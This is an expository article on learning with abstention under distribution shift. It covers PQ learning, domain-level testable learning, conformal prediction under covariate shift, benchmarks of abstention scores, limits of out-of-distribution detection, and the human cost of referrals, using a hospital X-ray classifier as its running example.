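Suppose the true rule is an interval, ε is 5%, and training produced h, the interval from 0.5 to 10. Of the target inputs, 20% are near 5, 2% are near 20, and the rest are well inside the source data. The interval from 0.5 to 1 fits the source data as well as h does but disagrees with h on the 20% near 5, so the algorithm declines to answer for any input between 1 and 10. An interval reaching to 30 disagrees with h on only the 2% near 20. Because 2% is less than ε, the algorithm stops and answers 0 for the inputs near 20, at the risk of being wrong on 2% of the target.

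The error bound follows from the stopping rule. The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2, so when the algorithm stops, h disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the target sample. In each round the algorithm refuses more than a fraction ε of that sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. It never refuses a training example, and if the class is not too rich, it rarely refuses new inputs from the source.

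For a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for any source D and any target T,

$$\mathrm{err}_T\le 2\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{refused}_D\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For the straight-line classifier with d = 3, a million scans each from the source and the target guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the target error is at most 3.7% and that the classifier refuses at most 1.9% of source scans. With 10,000 scans from each, the limits are 32% and 16%. Because of the square root, the limits shrink more slowly with added scans than in ordinary learning, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method has a better rate.

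No method can limit refusals at every target, since some targets contain nothing the learner could label. The share refused at a target is at most the share refused at the source plus the total variation distance between the two. If 30% of the fourth hospital's scans show children and the adults are like those at the source hospitals, the classifier refuses at most 31.9% of that hospital's scans.

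The error bound limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those the classifier declines to answer. If the classifier answered only 10% of the scans at some clinic, an error of 3.7% of all scans could mean that 37% of its answers were wrong.

The learner also needs a batch of target inputs, so this is not strictly domain generalization. A hospital, for example, could collect a month of scans and then compute which to refuse. The batch is necessary because a target may consist largely of near-copies of one input that the classifier gets wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters by filling half of the test set with slightly altered copies of misclassified letters. SelectiveNet, a method that decides what to refuse without seeing target inputs, failed on the copies. It did well on another test, in which the training letters were all lower-case and half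 of the test letters were capitals, refusing 46% with an error of 0.8%. A simple version of the new approach, which trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, did well on both tests.

### When the true rule is outside the class

The guarantee can fail badly if the true rule is not in the class, as in the impossibility proof's example of odd and even points. The thresholds that fit the source all agree on practically the whole target, so the learner almost never declines to answer and is wrong almost everywhere.

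A richer class is more likely to contain the correct classifier but leads to more refusals. A large neural network can fit its training data in so many ways that at least two of them will disagree on almost any new input. Developers therefore have to choose a class small enough to allow answers but large enough to contain the correct classifier, and they can't confirm from the source data that they succeeded.

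Small violations of the assumptions also weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose the best function in the class has an error of at most η in both domains. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that the target error and the share of source inputs refused will both be below √(η/8). If η is 2%, this limit is 5%.

### Refusing a whole domain

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the function with the fewest errors, which can take impractically long even for straight-line boundaries in many dimensions. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by allowing a cruder kind of refusal. Their learner sees the same data but either accepts the whole target domain or rejects it. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

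- if it accepts, its classifier's error on the target is at most ε;
- if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

The second condition rules out a learner that rejects everything. Neither condition assumes anything about the target's inputs.

One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs, such as the average brightness of each lung and the average product of the two. The average of any polynomial of degree k depends only on moments up to that degree. Suppose two such polynomials, one above the true rule and one below it, are close together on average at the source. If the target has the same moments, they are close together there too, and a polynomial fitted to the source labels will also work at the target. The number of moments grows quickly with the degree. For 100 inputs, it rises from 5,150 at degree 2 to about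 4.6 million at degree 4.

Another test applies the agreement rule to a whole domain. In the threshold example, the functions that fit the training data disagree only between 0.48 and 0.52. The learner counts the target inputs in that gap and accepts the domain if there are few. It could accept a domain whose inputs are all near 5.

These algorithms assume that the source inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Even with this assumption, some classes are much harder to learn this way than in the ordinary setting. Klivans and colleagues prove that for convex sets in d dimensions, the running time must grow exponentially with d, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the square root of d.

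A domain-level test can also be too strict. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the moment test may reject a domain because of a tiny shift. A hospital with a few unusual scans would then get no answers for any patient. Goel and colleagues replaced the test with one that removes outliers and tolerates moderate shifts. This approach also gave the first efficient algorithms for refusing individual inputs.

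Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient learner that rejects whole domains can be turned into one that refuses single inputs, if both have to work for every source distribution. When the original learner rejects a domain, it has detected some difference between source and target inputs. The conversion combines many of these weak signals to divide the input space into regions, and the new learner refuses inputs in regions where almost all inputs come from the target. The result also means that without assumptions about the source, even straight-line boundaries are probably too hard to learn efficiently with either kind of refusal. They can be learned efficiently if the learner may choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the target.

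*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes refusing single inputs much faster for several classes of functions, including rules of the form "fever and cough, or low oxygen and chest pain". It also bounds the error when no function fits perfectly. Suppose one function has an error of 1% in both domains, and no function has a lower error in the source domain. If the learner may refuse up to 10% of source inputs, the bound on target error is 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1, or 21%, plus a small allowance. If it may refuse up to half of them, the bound falls to 5%, plus a small allowance.

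The bounds for imperfect rules all contain some version of λ, the lowest combined error that one function can reach on source and target. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removed another term, the lowest possible source error, by changing what the learner optimizes, but λ remains. If radiologists at the fourth hospital label the same scans differently, the learner may accept the domain and still have a high error there.

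### Conformal prediction: sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction lets a classifier return a set of answers. For a chest X-ray, the set might contain "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or both, and a set with both is in effect a refusal to answer.

The usual version starts with a trained classifier and a separate calibration set. For each calibration patient, it computes a score that is high when the classifier gave the correct label a low probability. With 99 patients and a target of 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 90th-smallest score. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

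The set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time because the 100 patients are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest (ties can only increase the chance). The argument works for any classifier and any distribution, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

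The guarantee is an average over patients, so a rare group could have much lower coverage. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reproduces a proof that a method can't guarantee 90% coverage at every input for all distributions without returning sets of infinite expected size. The proof applies when the answer is a number, such as days in hospital, and the inputs are continuous measurements.

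Images from a new hospital break the exchangeability assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested conformal prediction on the Camelyon17 tumour images and found that coverage met its target on familiar data but not under domain shift. Changing only the proportion of tumour images also broke the coverage guarantee.

Under covariate shift, weights can repair it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each calibration patient the same weight as importance weighting does, w(x) = T(x)/D(x). The new patient also gets a weight. Because the new patient's true score is unknown, the method treats it as infinite, and this score's share of the total weight is

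$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

If this share exceeds 10%, the finite scores make up less than 90% of the weight, so the cut-off becomes infinite and the set contains every label. With 99 calibration patients of weight 1, this happens when the new patient's weight is above 11. With 9,999, the limit rises to 1,111. For a child at a hospital whose classifier was calibrated only on adults, the ratio is infinite, and no amount of adult data will produce a smaller set. The doctor gets the answer "pneumonia or no pneumonia", which is certain to be right but doesn't help with the diagnosis.

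The method needs the correct weights to do this. Without them, it may return a single confident label for a child, with no guarantee. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that the weights are rarely known and that errors in estimating them invalidate the exact guarantee. It also proves that no method with bounded prediction sets can guarantee coverage for every set under an unknown shift, because the method must produce each set before the outcome is observed, and a shift can move the outcome outside any bounded set.

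A weaker guarantee is still possible if the true answers arrive later. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), an online method by Gibbs and Candès guarantees the target coverage on average over a long stream of cases, even under arbitrary shifts. But if 10% of the patients are children, a method could reach 90% coverage by being right about every adult and wrong about every child.

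### Abstention on the standard benchmarks

Developers who use neural networks usually can't check whether all the functions that fit the training data agree on an input, so they have the classifier decline inputs with a high score for unfamiliarity. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* tested nine such scores with nine classifiers on 32 tasks, each with one unseen target domain. The tasks came from six collections in the DomainBed repository, including SVIRO, a set of car-interior images that was not among the original seven.

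The researchers set each threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of held-out source images, since they could not use the target to choose it. The table compares two scores. Deep-KNN measures the distance from an image to the nearest training image, using the network's internal features. The softmax score refuses images on which the classifier's confidence is low. All figures are medians, and the changes are in percentage points:

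| Collection | Deep-KNN: refused | Gain in target accuracy | Compared with source accuracy | Softmax: refused | Gain in target accuracy | Compared with source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 34% | +11 | 0 | 16% | +7 | −4 |
| Office-Home | 18% | +8 | −13 | 16% | +8 | −12 |
| VLCS | 13% | +2 | −9 | 7% | +2 | −10 |
| Terra Incognita | 63% | +32 | −8 | 15% | +4 | −38 |
| DomainNet | 15% | +4 | −6 | 6% | +3 | −8 |
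| SVIRO | 72% | +4 | 0 | 40% | +4 | 0 |

Refusing inputs raised accuracy in every collection, but in four of the six, accuracy on the accepted images was still lower than on source images. The share refused also varied widely, although every threshold refused 5% of source images. On the wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, the distance score worked far better than softmax. On the car interiors, the distance score had to refuse 72% of the images to achieve the same gain that softmax achieved by refusing 40%.

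The most worrying results are for domains whose images received scores similar to those of the training data. In one part of VLCS, Deep-KNN accepted 98% of the images, but accuracy on them was 27 points below source accuracy. On DomainNet's quick drawings, it accepted 78%, and accuracy on those was 48 points below source accuracy. Classifiers trained with specialized domain generalization methods were no more accurate on accepted images than those trained with ERM.

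The researchers also tried to set the threshold by accuracy. They used source data to estimate how the risk of error rises with the score, then accepted only images whose predicted risk was low enough to match source accuracy. With ViM, a score that combines the network's features and outputs, this worked for most domains but left few images to classify. It failed in some domains because the relation between score and error can change when the data changes.

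The researchers replaced up to a quarter of some test sets with images that belonged to none of the known classes. For example, they added sketches of alarm clocks and bats to a test for a classifier that had never been trained on either. ViM was best at rejecting these images. Scores based only on the classifier's outputs did less well, since a network can label an alarm clock a guitar with high confidence. But ViM and Deep-KNN also rejected many images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

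No score for unfamiliarity is best for every kind of unfamiliar image. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) used thresholds that refused 5% of a set of ordinary ImageNet photos. With these thresholds, a nearest-neighbour score let through 10.5% of texture photos, 58.5% of iNaturalist nature photos, and 73.3% of images from NINCO, whose unknown classes look similar to ImageNet's. Another distance-based score let through 30.8% of the NINCO images but 28% of the textures. Adjusting how the networks combined unfamiliarity with ordinary confidence usually helped, but only by a few points.

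### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Better scores may improve these results, but no detector can work in every case. A learner has to classify familiar inputs and flag those from unknown classes, with an error that approaches the best possible as the training set grows. Extending 2022 work with colleagues, Fang (2024) proves in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that under several sets of conditions no algorithm can learn this task from familiar data alone.

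One obstacle is overlap between familiar and new cases. Suppose a new disease sometimes produces the same X-ray as ordinary pneumonia. If two patients have that X-ray, one with each disease, a detector must flag both or neither. The better choice depends on how common the new disease is, and the training data contain no information about that.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide (their supports are separate) and the amount of data needed is allowed to depend on the distributions. It also extends the no-free-lunch theorem to detection. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and the training data do not determine whether an input in a gap is a familiar kind that happened not to appear or something new.

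Both papers also give conditions under which detection is learnable, and Fang argues that some of the impossibility conditions may not hold in practice. A detector for lung scans, for instance, may only need to recognize a limited range of other images. But developers then need to know something about the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give the example of a network that classifies shapes and is shown a known shape in a new colour. Whether it should be uncertain depends on whether colour matters, which the training data may not show.

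These theorems do not contradict the bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose learner refuses an input only when functions that fit the data disagree on it. The learner therefore doesn't have to detect everything unfamiliar, and it can answer at 5 if the true rule is a threshold. Its guarantee also assumes that some function in the class labels every input correctly, which fails for a patient with an unknown disease.

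### Someone else has to decide

When a classifier refuses an input, someone else has to make the decision. If the fourth hospital receives 1,000 scans a day and the classifier refuses 319 of them, the hospital's radiologists have to read those 319. If they are good at reading children's scans and have the time, the refusals prevent harm.

A rural clinic may have no radiologist to diagnose the children for whom the classifier declines to answer. If the clinic sends all of these children home untreated and 20% of them have pneumonia, the result is the same as if the classifier had answered "no pneumonia" for every one. A classifier that answered correctly for 90% of them might have helped them more, but nobody could have known its accuracy in advance.

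The standard rule for when to refuse compares the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of a referral. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the classifier should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. But the training data don't determine that chance in the unseen region, and the harm of a referral depends on who receives it.

The same applies to systems that act. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suggest that a self-driving car should hand control to a person when it meets something anomalous. This works only if the person is paying attention and has time to react. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to systems that learn by imitating an expert and may stop when conditions change. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm on a table but dangerous for a car in a motorway lane.

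Refusals can also fall mostly on people whom the training data underrepresent. A classifier trained on adults might refuse 2% of adults and every child. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such differences can be harmful in themselves, and that developers might use refusals instead of collecting representative data. They prefer a more diverse training set where possible, even at greater expense. Refusals can help build one if the hospital keeps the radiologists' answers, because each child's scan they label adds an example of a kind the training data lacked.
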